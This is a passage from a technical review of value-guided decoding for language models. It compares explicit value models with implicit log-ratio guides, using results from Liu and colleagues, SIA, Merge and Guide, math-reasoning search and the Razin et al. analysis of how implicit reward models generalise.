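Liu and colleagues timed such a case, with Llama 2 70B as the base model and a pair of 7B models as the guide. Tokenwise guidance with the log-ratio took much longer than chunk-level search with an explicit value model, which added little time. They attribute the difference to how often the guiding models have to run. But they timed only one prompt and changed both the kind of value model and the decoding method, so the result doesn't show that implicit value models are inherently slower. An explicit value model with a scalar head would need even more evaluations if it scored every token.

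Chunk-level search needs few evaluations in the table, but it still takes a lot of compute overall because the base model writes four times as many tokens. The extra tokens add little delay if the hardware can generate four continuations in parallel, though an operator serving many users at once has less spare capacity for this.

### What the decoder needs from the base model

Tokenwise guidance multiplies probabilities token by token, so the base model and the guiding models have to split text into tokens in the same way. If the base model has one token for "gripping" but the guiding models split the word into "grip" and "ping", they have no single log-ratio for that token, and their log-ratio for "grip" also covers words such as "grips". Zhou and colleagues could therefore use tokenwise guidance from GPT-2 on larger GPT-2 models, but not on Llama 2 or Llama 3.

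FUDGE has the same requirement. Yang and Klein note that its classifier works with any base model that shares its tokenisation, and that the decoder needs only the base model's output scores, not its weights. A scalar value model could in principle avoid this requirement by converting each candidate back to text and tokenising it again. But many candidates are fragments of words, which the value model may rarely have seen at the end of a text. A vocabulary-sized head can't do this, because its outputs correspond to fixed tokens.

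Ranking chunks doesn't require the base model and the value model to share a vocabulary, or access to the base model's probabilities. The decoder turns the base model's tokens into text, and the value model splits that text into its own tokens. For a log-ratio, only the tuned policy and the reference policy have to share a vocabulary, which they normally do because the tuned policy was trained from the reference policy.

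Chunk-level search therefore also works with a model available only through a company's interface. Zhou and colleagues used it to steer GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. They chose long chunks of 100 tokens because the interface did not store results between requests, so each new chunk meant processing the whole prefix again. A 300-token response needs three rounds with 100-token chunks and ten with 30-token chunks.

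### Steering only the uncertain tokens

Much of the work in tokenwise guidance goes into tokens that were never in doubt. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* reduces the cost by consulting an explicit value model only when the base model is uncertain. The method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H(h) = −Σ_z π_base(z | h) · log π_base(z | h).

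Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. If the entropy H(h) is above a threshold, the decoder scores the ten most likely tokens and applies the explicit rule. Otherwise it samples from the base model. The best threshold was close to 1.0 across models and tasks.

With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39, so SIA would steer that choice. The probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after "The acting was" give an entropy of 0.90, so SIA would not steer that one. It would also not steer the choice between "long" and "moving" in the film review, which has an entropy of 0.61 but a large effect on the chance of praise. Entropy measures how widely the base model spreads probability across tokens, not how much the choice affects the rest of the text. The paper acknowledges that some low-entropy tokens have large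 effects later on.

Entropy was the most reliable of the criteria the researchers compared for choosing which tokens to steer. Choosing tokens at random did worse throughout. Steering only the first tokens of a response was competitive on harmful requests, where the early words often determine whether the model refuses, but did poorly on general instructions. A criterion based on how far back the model's attention reached gave less consistent gains.

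SIA also trains its value model differently. Controlled Decoding's CD-FUDGE loss pulls the prediction for every prefix towards the final reward, whereas SIA's loss pulls only the average prediction over the response towards it. Under SIA's loss, a two-token review with a reward of 1 can therefore have predictions of 0.2 and 1.8. These scores are closer to per-token contributions that average to the reward, and they no longer estimate the base-policy value. The loss alone doesn't determine how to divide the reward among tokens.

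The averaged loss nonetheless produced more useful scores in practice than the usual loss. When the researchers inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." halfway through responses, a Qwen3 1.7B value model trained with the averaged loss scored it 4.8 standard deviations below the surrounding text, compared with 1.3 for the usual loss. At the start of a response, the usual loss gave the clearer signal. With every token steered, the averaged loss raised the reward on AlpacaEval instructions from 3.13 to 5.53, as measured by a separate reward model.

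The main experiments varied the share of steered tokens. Results usually peaked between 20% and 80%, and steering more tokens brought no further gain or made the text worse. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 10 on 100 prompts from each test. HEx-PHI consists of harmful requests. The last column shows the ratings for the version of the model that its developer trained to follow instructions.

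| Test and base model | Unsteered | Every token steered | SIA | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, Qwen3 1.7B | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| HEx-PHI, Qwen3 4B | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| HEx-PHI, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3 1.7B | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3 4B | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

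SIA and full steering are within 0.25 points in every row but one. The evidence that sparse steering saves work with little loss of quality is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves quality. The results also depend on the base model. With steering, both Qwen3 models matched or outperformed their developer's tuned versions, but Llama 3.2 3B stayed well below its own. The unsteered Llama models often repeated themselves or copied the prompt, and a value model can only choose among the tokens that the base model proposes.

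Steering about 20% of the tokens was usually enough to match best-of-8 sampling. The paper estimates that this takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary decoding, because ten evaluations at a fifth of the tokens average two per token. Adding the base model's own run brings the total to three per token, still well below the eight full responses that best-of-8 requires.

The researchers also combined SIA with best-of-N sampling, which then needed fewer drafts to reach the same quality. Sampling time fell from 59 to 11 seconds with Qwen3 1.7B, from 85 to 9 seconds with Qwen3 4B, and from 51 to 3 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B. These comparisons are with unsteered best-of-N, so they don't isolate the benefit of skipping tokens. Memory use roughly doubled because the value model was as large as the base model.

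Skipping tokens should save less computation with a log-ratio or a vocabulary-sized head. SIA saves ten evaluations for each token it skips, while a log-ratio would save two and a vocabulary-sized head would save one. The guiding models would also have to process the skipped tokens before scoring the next uncertain one, although they could do so in a single parallel run.

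## Which kind guides better in direct comparisons?

Which kind guides better depends on how the decoder uses it. The most thorough comparison found implicit value models (log-ratios) better for steering single tokens and explicit value models better for ranking chunks. A later experiment, which steered only single tokens, found explicit value models much better on one task, equal on another and slightly worse on a third. A fair test would train both kinds on the same data and use them with the same base model and decoding procedure. Most experiments fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

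### One explicit value model, two uses

Mudgal and colleagues trained only explicit value models, but used them both token by token and in blockwise best-of-K. They compared both uses with best-of-N sampling and with copies of the base model, PaLM 2-XXS, tuned by PPO, DPO or identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with different regularisation. Every method has a setting that controls how far it moves from the base model, so they plotted each method's gain against its KL divergence.

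The tuned copies allow an indirect comparison with implicit guidance, because sampling from the DPO copy is equivalent to steering PaLM 2-XXS with that copy's log-ratio at λ = 1.

When the reward was response length, tokenwise guidance gave a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than the DPO and IPO copies. Blockwise guidance with CD-Q did better still. It matched best-of-50 with six samples per block. Blockwise guidance with CD-FUDGE did much worse, probably because its length predictions were very noisy.

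The results were different for helpfulness and harmlessness, where a larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared each response with one from the unsteered base model. Tokenwise guidance improved little on the tuned copies. Blockwise guidance raised the win rate substantially with both CD-Q and CD-FUDGE, but neither matched best-of-N. On Reddit summaries, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-N.

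Score quality is a likely reason for the difference. Length is easy to predict, but these value models identified the preferred assistant response only about 63% of the time. Such errors matter more when the candidates differ by a single token.

To equalise the compute used for generation, Mudgal and colleagues applied best-of-N sampling to the DPO copy, with as many samples as blockwise guidance used per block. On the length objective, blockwise CD-Q beat the DPO copy at 4, 8 and 16 samples, and its lead grew with the number of samples.

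They also used CD-Q to steer the DPO copy. At a KL divergence of about 5, half from tuning and half from the search, this combination did about as well with 8 samples per block as CD-Q did with 32 on the untuned model. So a tuned policy and an explicit value model worked well together for helpfulness and harmlessness. With only four samples, however, steering the DPO copy was no better than picking the best of four finished responses from it.

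Steering towards helpfulness and harmlessness made responses longer as a side effect. Subtracting a length score during blockwise decoding kept the length unchanged without retraining, but reduced the gain in win rate.

### Both kinds in both roles

Liu and colleagues made the comparison missing from Controlled Decoding. They trained an explicit and an implicit value model and tried both in tokenwise guidance and in chunk-level search. They also combined the two procedures, using one value model to steer the tokens and either the same model or the other to rank the chunks.

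The first tests used film reviews and summaries of Reddit posts, with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. For the reviews, this was a sentiment classifier that agreed with held-out labels 92.8% of the time, and the reward was the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". For the summaries, it was a Llama 2 7B model fitted to human comparisons, which agreed with held-out labels 73.6% of the time.

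Liu and colleagues used the gold rewards to label pairs of texts, drawing each preference at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. Both value models started from the smallest GPT-2 and learned from these pairs:

- For the log-ratio, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the preferred and rejected texts to get the reference policy, then applied DPO to get the tuned policy.
- For the explicit value model, they fitted a reward model to the pairs, then trained a scorer on prefixes with the CD-FUDGE loss, using that reward model's scores as targets.

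They then steered three larger GPT-2 models and measured the gold reward on 1,000 prompts. Chunk-level search kept four unfinished responses, sampled four continuations of each and ranked the continuations every five tokens.

In chunk-level search, the explicit value model raised the reward considerably on both tasks, and the log-ratio raised it less. In tokenwise guidance, the log-ratio clearly improved the film reviews, while the explicit value model had almost no effect. The best results on both tasks came from steering tokens with the log-ratio and ranking chunks with the explicit value model. Liu and colleagues call this combination Integrated Value Guidance (IVG).

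They suggest that sentiment often depends on single words, such as "like" instead of "dislike", while a good summary depends on the wider context. This could explain why tokenwise guidance affects the tasks differently. It doesn't explain why the explicit value model helped so little when guiding individual tokens in the film reviews, where single words matter most.

### Results on AlpacaEval 2

The larger test used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo judged each response against one of its own, and the win rates are corrected for its preference for longer answers. All four base models had already been trained to follow instructions.

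Liu and colleagues prepared two sets of 7B guides. For the Tulu set, they took the log-ratio from two published models, Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO, and based the explicit value model on one of the best-ranked reward models available. For the Ultra set, they built both kinds of guide from Llama 2 7B and the UltraFeedback data.

The table gives length-corrected win rates in percent. In the last column, the log-ratio steers the tokens and the explicit value model ranks the chunks.

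| Base model and guides | Unsteered | Log-ratio on tokens | Log-ratio on chunks | Explicit on chunks | IVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Tulu | 10.04 | 10.09 | 11.96 | 13.76 | 16.46 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, Tulu | 16.93 | 16.07 | 18.57 | 19.32 | 20.72 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Tulu | 19.51 | 19.62 | 22.77 | 27.50 | 26.51 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, Tulu | 25.58 | 25.32 | 28.62 | 32.49 | 33.75 |
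| Llama 2 7B Chat, Ultra | 10.04 | 11.53 | 12.36 | 13.31 | 15.92 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, Ultra | 16.93 | 17.85 | 18.20 | 19.82 | 21.69 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Ultra | 19.51 | 19.64 | 22.78 | 26.78 | 26.46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, Ultra | 25.58 | 25.11 | 28.76 | 31.57 | 29.99 |

The explicit value model ranked chunks better than the log-ratio did in every row. Ranking chunks with the value model also beat using it for best-of-4 sampling in every row, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. Both methods considered four candidates at a time, so the gain came from scoring the text before it was complete.

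The token column gives much weaker support for the other half of the pattern. Steering tokens with the log-ratio alone changed the win rate by −0.9 to +1.5 points. If each comparison counted as either a win or a loss, the standard error of a 20% win rate on 805 prompts would be about 1.4 points, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

The log-ratio looks better than the explicit value model here mainly because explicit tokenwise guidance did badly. Liu and colleagues didn't compute win rates for explicit tokenwise guidance, but they scored its responses with two separate reward models. With the Tulu guides, the score from one reward model, UltraRM, stayed at about 1.2 for Llama 2 7B Chat but fell from 2.05 to −8.01 for Mistral. They had chosen the guidance strength on Llama 2 7B Chat and kept it for the other models, so it may have been far too high for Mistral.

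For Llama 2 7B Chat with the Tulu guides, steering tokens with only the log-ratio added 0.05 points, and ranking chunks with only the explicit value model added 3.72. Doing both added 6.42. A plausible reason is that the log-ratio changes which chunks the base model proposes, and the explicit value model then discards the poor ones. Using the log-ratio for both tokens and chunks gave only 11.76%, slightly less than using it for chunks alone.

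The combination beat explicit chunk search in all four Llama rows but in only one of the four rows for Mistral and Mixtral. In the best-known result, the combination raised Mistral from 19.51% to 26.51%, but the score rose to 27.50% without token steering. For Mistral, the order depends on the length correction. Before the correction, the combination leads 25.15% to 24.21% with the Tulu guides and 23.60% to 22.23% with the Ultra guides.

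### How fair was the comparison?

With the Tulu guides, the explicit value model has an advantage because it learned from a stronger reward model than the log-ratio did. Both kinds of Ultra guide use the same data and starting model, which removes much of this advantage. Averaged over the four base models, the explicit value model leads in ranking chunks by 2.8 points with the Tulu guides and 2.3 with the Ultra guides. The stronger reward model therefore seems to explain only a small part of the lead.

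The explicit value model learned from prefixes in preference data rather than from responses written by the base models it steered, which complicates both sets of results. As with FUDGE's formality classifier, its scores are therefore not base-policy values for the steered models. This makes the good results in chunk search more impressive, but it also means that the poor tokenwise results may come from the training data rather than from a general weakness of explicit value models.

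Liu and colleagues used only DPO for the log-ratio and only the CD-FUDGE loss for the explicit value model. They acknowledge that other training methods could change the results, and that they have no theory to explain the pattern. The difference between tokens and chunks may therefore not hold for other value models.

### Two goals at once

*Merge and Guide* provides a separate test of tokenwise guidance, and its explicit value models did much better than those of Liu and colleagues. Users in this experiment wanted two qualities in a response and assigned a weight to each. The three tasks were helpful and harmless dialogue, helpful and humorous dialogue, and Reddit summaries that were both good and faithful to the post.

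For each pair of weights, the researchers built a base model by averaging the parameters of several Llama 2 7B models, which they had tuned with PPO on different mixtures of the two rewards. They then steered this base model with value models for the two qualities. The explicit value models had a vocabulary-sized head. The implicit ones used the PPO models as tuned policies and the pre-PPO model as the reference policy.

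The results are reported as hypervolume. Each choice of weights produces an average score on each of the two rewards, which we can plot as a point. That point and a fixed reference point with low scores are opposite corners of a rectangle. Hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

Suppose the reference point is (0, 0) and a method reaches (3, 1) and (1, 2). The rectangles from the reference point to these points have areas of 3 and 2 and overlap by 1, so the hypervolume is 4. If the second point improves to (2, 2), the areas are 3 and 4 with an overlap of 2, and the hypervolume rises to 5. A point that is worse than another on both rewards adds nothing. The scale depends on the rewards and the reference point, so we can compare hypervolumes only within a task.

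"Merged" in the table means the researchers averaged the parameters of the value models for the two qualities and ran the result as one model.

| Guidance | Helpful and humorous | Helpful and harmless | Good and faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.46 | 6.87 | 2.56 |
| Log-ratio | 9.65 | 7.12 | 2.64 |
| Explicit | 10.95 | 7.18 | 2.58 |
| Log-ratio, merged | 9.65 | 7.17 | 2.72 |
| Explicit, merged | 10.09 | 7.04 | 2.50 |

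With separate value models, explicit guidance did much better than the log-ratio on humour, raising the hypervolume over no guidance by 15.8% compared with 2.0%. The two were nearly equal on helpful and harmless dialogue. On summaries, the log-ratio was slightly ahead, and the explicit value models added less than 1%.

Merging hurt the explicit value models on every task. On humour, it removed more than half of their gain, and on summaries it left them below the unguided base model. Merging hurt the log-ratio less, partly because the researchers used a more elaborate method to combine its policies, which requires them to share a starting policy. With plain averaging, the log-ratio's hypervolume on helpful and harmless dialogue dropped from 7.17 to 7.02, about the same as for merged explicit guidance. On summaries it dropped from 2.72 to 2.68, still well ahead of merged explicit guidance.

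*Merge and Guide* attributes the gap on humour to unstable PPO training. The humour policy repeatedly moved too far from its reference policy, so the researchers had to stop training it early, and the resulting log-ratio was noisy. The explicit value models for humour, helpfulness and harmlessness trained smoothly, reaching about 80% validation accuracy within a few thousand steps. The explicit value model for faithfulness took longer and fluctuated more, which fits the weak result of explicit guidance on summaries.

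The experiment doesn't confirm this explanation, because the researchers didn't repeat the test with a well-trained humour policy. The design may also have disadvantaged the log-ratio. Each base model was already a mixture of the PPO models that supplied the log-ratios, so implicit guidance mostly pushed it further in a direction it had already moved. The explicit value models added information from separate training.

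The smaller differences may be noise, since the hypervolumes have no error bars. Every hypervolume also relies on reward models. An additional check used GPT-4 to judge responses, but it covered only merged explicit guidance and a competing method, so it doesn't help compare explicit and implicit value models.

Controllability measures whether giving a quality more weight raises its reward. It is the share of pairs of weight settings in which both rewards change in the direction of the weights. All the guided versions scored between 0.945 and 1.000. The 11 settings form 55 pairs, so the lowest score means three pairs failed. Neither kind of value model has a clear advantage on this measure.

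The researchers also added a beam search to merged log-ratio guidance on the summaries. Hypervolume rose from 2.68 to 2.93, but controllability fell slightly and generation took nearly twice as long. They didn't run the same search with explicit value models, so we can't tell whether the advantage Liu and colleagues found for ranking chunks would appear here too.

### What each kind costs

In *Merge and Guide*, training an explicit value model took 22 GPU hours on average, and each quality needed its own model. The implicit value models needed no extra training because the PPO models already existed. Developers without suitable tuned policies would have to do the preference training first.

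Guiding decoding toward two qualities takes two extra model runs per token with explicit value models and four with log-ratios. Merging the models reduces these to one and two, respectively, and nearly halves the total running time. For users with many goals, merging may matter more than the kind of value model, but the explicit value models lost more quality when merged.

### Comparisons in mathematical reasoning

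Mathematics tests avoid one weakness of the other tests because a program, rather than a reward model, can check the final answer. Yuan and colleagues compared explicit scorers with their own log-ratios on the same task, picking the best of several finished solutions to competition problems.

The explicit scorers were process reward models, which rate each step of a solution. Yuan and colleagues retrained two types, Math-Shepherd and AutoPSV, on their own problems and solutions. Math-Shepherd estimates a step's value by generating several completions from it and checking how many reach the right answer. AutoPSV first trains a verifier on final answers, then uses the verifier's predictions to label the steps.

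The log-ratio trained with DPO picked correct solutions 50.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for Math-Shepherd and 45.7% for AutoPSV. The two best published process reward models, which were trained on different data, reached 49.1%. But the log-ratio trained with KTO only matched AutoPSV, so a log-ratio's advantage depends on its training loss.

The difference in training computation is clearer. With ten steps per solution and eight completions per step, Math-Shepherd generates 80 completions to label one solution. Data collection and training took about 38.8 times as much computation for Math-Shepherd as for a log-ratio trained with cross-entropy. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the log-ratio's training did not improve it.

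The log-ratio is slower to use because it needs a second model. Generating and scoring solutions from Mistral 7B took about 50% longer with the log-ratio than with an explicit scorer. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was only 10%, because generating the solutions took most of the time.

Both kinds of model scored only finished solutions in this test, so neither steered decoding. A scorer that guides a search has to judge partial solutions. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) distinguishes predicting whether the steps so far are correct from predicting whether the solution will end in the right answer. Labelling every step with the correctness of the final answer, much as FUDGE does with attributes, trains a model to predict whether the solution will end in the right answer.

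Guiding decoding with a scorer trained on the correctness of steps can give disappointing results. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a 72B process reward model chose each step from eight candidates generated by Qwen2.5 7B. This worked only slightly better than using a 72B reward model to pick the best of eight finished solutions. The paper notes that the best-looking step may not lead to the right answer, and suggests that value models suit search better because they predict the final outcome.

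Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested such a value model on long solutions. They made 2.5 million training examples by cutting off solutions written by four DeepSeek models at random points and having the smallest model, with 1.5B parameters, finish them. They trained an explicit 1.5B value model on these examples to predict whether each solution would be correct, wrong or unfinished at the length limit. Its predicted probability of a correct answer estimates the base-policy value for the 1.5B DeepSeek model. When that DeepSeek model is also the base model, the value model has been trained on endings written by the model it guides, unlike the explicit value model of Liu and colleagues.

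During the search, the base model wrote two continuations of 4,096 tokens for each unfinished solution, and the value model determined which to keep. A weighted vote then chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. The table shows accuracy on four high-school mathematics competitions with a budget of 256 solutions. The middle column shows results for the weighted vote on independent solutions, without search.

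| Scorer | Vote only | Search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (simple majority) | 39.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math process reward model, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Explicit value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |

The two 7B process reward models gained almost nothing from search. Wang and colleagues suggest that the long solutions were too different from the models' training data. The Bradley–Terry model is a closer comparison because it is the same size as the value model and learned from the same dataset, but only from finished solutions. It scored 3.4 points lower in the search, which suggests that training on prefixes helps. It still gained from search, which agrees with the evidence from ARGS that ordinary reward models carry some information about unfinished text.

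Two further tests show where the gain came from. Choosing continuations at random, while keeping the final weighted vote, gave lower accuracy than choosing them with the value model. When the researchers replaced the vote with the single highest-scoring solution, search no longer brought the same benefit. The value model was evidently better at improving a group of solutions than at identifying the best one.

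Wang and colleagues also varied the block size from 16 to 16,384 tokens on one of the competitions. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at every budget they tried, and accuracy declined with smaller blocks. The guided solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, so the value model intervened only about three times in each. Scoring this rarely takes well under 1% of the computation used to write the solutions. Mudgal and colleagues also found that longer blocks worked better in dialogue, although their longest was 32 tokens.

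The main comparison didn't include a log-ratio, so it supports explicit value models for this kind of search but doesn't show that they guide better than implicit ones. *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026) also uses explicit scores for reasoning in chunks. A language model proposes several next chunks, and a frozen value model scores the resulting prefixes. The search then extends the candidates and averages the scores of the continuations, so a chunk's estimate doesn't depend on a single evaluation.

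## Why do the two kinds make different errors?

An explicit and an implicit model can rank the same texts differently even when they learn from the same preferences. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two as reward models, which score finished responses, to find the cause. Both started from the same language model and learned from the same response pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. They differed only in how they computed the score. The explicit model used an extra output layer, while the implicit one used β times the log-ratio of the whole response. Razin and colleagues conclude that the implicit model relies more on the particular words in a response.

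### Why a log-probability leans on wording

When a language model processes a text, it computes a representation, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The explicit reward model scores the text by multiplying these numbers by learned weights and adding up the results. Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l changes the score of a new response y′ to a prompt x′. To simplify the mathematics, they held the representations fixed and trained only the final layer of each model.

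For the explicit model, the change is proportional to

f(x′, y′) · (f(x, y_w) − f(x, y_l)),

where f is the representation and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. The new response gains if its representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. Its words matter only through the representation.

For the implicit model, every token a of the new response interacts with every token b of the training responses. Each pair contributes the similarity between the representations of the two prefixes, multiplied by

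c = [a = b] − π(a | prefix of b) − π(b | prefix of a) + Σ_z π(z | prefix of a) · π(z | prefix of b).

The bracket is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Contributions from the preferred response are added to the new score, and those from the rejected response are subtracted. c is positive if the tokens are the same and can be negative if they differ, especially when each token would be likely in the other's place. This is often true of synonyms, so raising the score of one can lower the score of the other.

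Suppose annotators prefer "The acting was superb" to "The acting was flat", and no training pair contains "brilliant" or "dreadful". The language model gives "superb" and "brilliant" a probability of 0.3 each, and "flat" and "dreadful" 0.2 each. The explicit model's representation is a single number for praise, which is 1 for "superb", 0.9 for "brilliant", −1 for "flat" and −0.9 for "dreadful". The table shows how one step changes each score, in arbitrary units that are comparable only within a column.

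| Last word | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| superb (preferred) | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| brilliant | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| flat (rejected) | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| dreadful | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The explicit model raises "brilliant" along with "superb" and lowers "dreadful" along with "flat". The implicit model lowers "brilliant" and "dreadful" by the same amount, only because the probabilities have to add up to one, so it doesn't learn which is better.

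Razin and colleagues prove that if every response is a single token and the representations stay fixed, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens remains at 50% however long training continues. The explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones. In practice, training also changes the representations and responses have many tokens, so the theorem identifies a tendency but doesn't predict a particular model's accuracy.

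### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained four small language models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

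An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned something that led to wrong answers. The wording may have contributed. Two of the four rejected training responses began with "My judgement", and both preferred paraphrases began with "My response". With so few handwritten responses, an accidental overlap like this could have a large effect.

Razin and colleagues ran a larger test with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained reward models on 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback or 1,000 comparisons of maths solutions from RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found one that changed the meaning. They also used the maths and code tests from RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models. The table gives average accuracy.

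| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Maths | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
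| Maths | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit models were more accurate on every version of the chat test. But paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones, and translation lowered it more for the explicit models. Most of the gap was present on the original test. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test already changes the wording, because its responses are similar in meaning to the training responses but use different words. That is plausible, but it makes the chat results weaker evidence for the theory than those of the controlled test.

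The maths results fit the theory better. After training on maths, both kinds were about 97% accurate on new RewardMATH examples, but on the RewardBench solutions the implicit models fell to chance while the explicit models improved slightly. Implicit models trained on chat scored 73.7% on the same solutions. The implicit models evidently learned cues from the maths training that worked within RewardMATH but not on the RewardBench solutions.

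The implicit models often did better than the explicit ones when the subject changed as well as the wording. They did better on code after either kind of training, and on RewardBench maths after training on chat. Explicit models therefore do not always generalise better. Razin and colleagues do not have an explanation for the implicit models' advantage in these cases.

### Explanations that failed

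Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model doesn't have to learn to write good responses in order to recognise them. This contradicts a popular explanation for the gap, which is that an implicit model's task is harder because it is also a policy. To score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ, the tuned policy needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is 7.39. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a million attempts, a tuned policy that produces one about seven times in a million can still recognise correct answers perfectly.

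They confirmed this with the puzzle of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. The implicit models never produced a valid route when asked to write one, yet they distinguished valid from invalid routes in new graphs with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models.

Razin and colleagues tested whether two other differences between the kinds explain their different errors. An implicit model uses the representations of all the prefixes in a response, while an explicit one uses only the representation of the finished text, so they trained an explicit model on the average representation over the whole response. An implicit model also uses a reference policy, so they trained one without it. The pattern of results stayed the same in both cases, so neither difference explains the errors.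 The second test also suggests that GenARM's reward model, which scores text by log-probability alone, shares the implicit models' weakness.

A further variant prompts the language model to judge whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Although this score is also a token probability, the variant behaved much like the explicit models, with 71.4% accuracy on the chat test and 91.8% on RewardBench maths after maths training. The implicit models' errors therefore seem to come from scoring a response by the probability of its own words.

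### The earlier finding

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured a gap in accuracy between explicit and implicit models on unfamiliar data. They trained both kinds on one of three preference datasets, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Mistral 7B, and tested them on new examples from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on the familiar data, nearly a tie, and in more than 90% on the unfamiliar data. The implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average on the unfamiliar data, and by 7% at most.

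Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, but Llama 3 8B wrote new responses. The explicit model did better in both tests.

The two papers disagree about familiar data, where Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on chat. Training may explain some of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues chose a separate learning rate and number of passes through the data for each kind, while Razin and colleagues used the same settings for both and only 2,000 chat examples. The papers also used different subjects for their unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues concentrated on chat, instructions and summaries. They left for future work code and reasoning, where the implicit models later did well.

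The gap also affected further training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

### From finished responses to tokens and chunks

Both papers measure how well a model ranks finished responses, but a decoder has to rank prefixes. A reward model can be accurate on finished text and uninformative halfway through, so these accuracies don't carry over directly to guided decoding. Each test pair also consists of two separately written responses, whereas a decoder's candidates for the next token share all the preceding text.

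Reliance on wording could still help explain why log-ratios did relatively well on single tokens and less well on chunks in the tests of integrated value guidance, though this is an inference that neither paper tested. When two candidates share a prefix, errors in the earlier tokens' scores cancel, leaving only the error for the new token. Two chunks of 30 tokens can express the same content in different words, and the log-ratio then adds up 30 errors for each chunk. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.2, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.2 · √30, or about 1.1. An explicit model instead scores each chunk once, after reading all of it.

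This explanation fits guidance by chunks better than guidance by tokens. A model that lowers the score of "brilliant" when it should raise it also misleads token-level guidance, so dependence on wording is never an advantage in itself. The explanation also doesn't account for *Merge and Guide*, where explicit models guided single tokens well. One could test it directly by paraphrasing the candidate chunks and checking how often each kind of value model changes its ranking.

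### Small differences between neighbouring prefixes

Explicit value models can struggle to distinguish between candidate tokens. One token rarely changes the expected reward much, so a small error in the estimates can hide the difference between two candidates.

A prefix's value under the base policy is the average value of the prefixes one token longer. The changes in value along a response therefore average zero, and their expected squares add up to the variance of the final reward. Suppose the base model's responses to a problem are all 200 tokens long and half of them are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The variance is 0.25, so the average squared change per token is 0.25 / 200, and the typical change is about 0.035. Over 30 tokens, the typical change is about 0.19.

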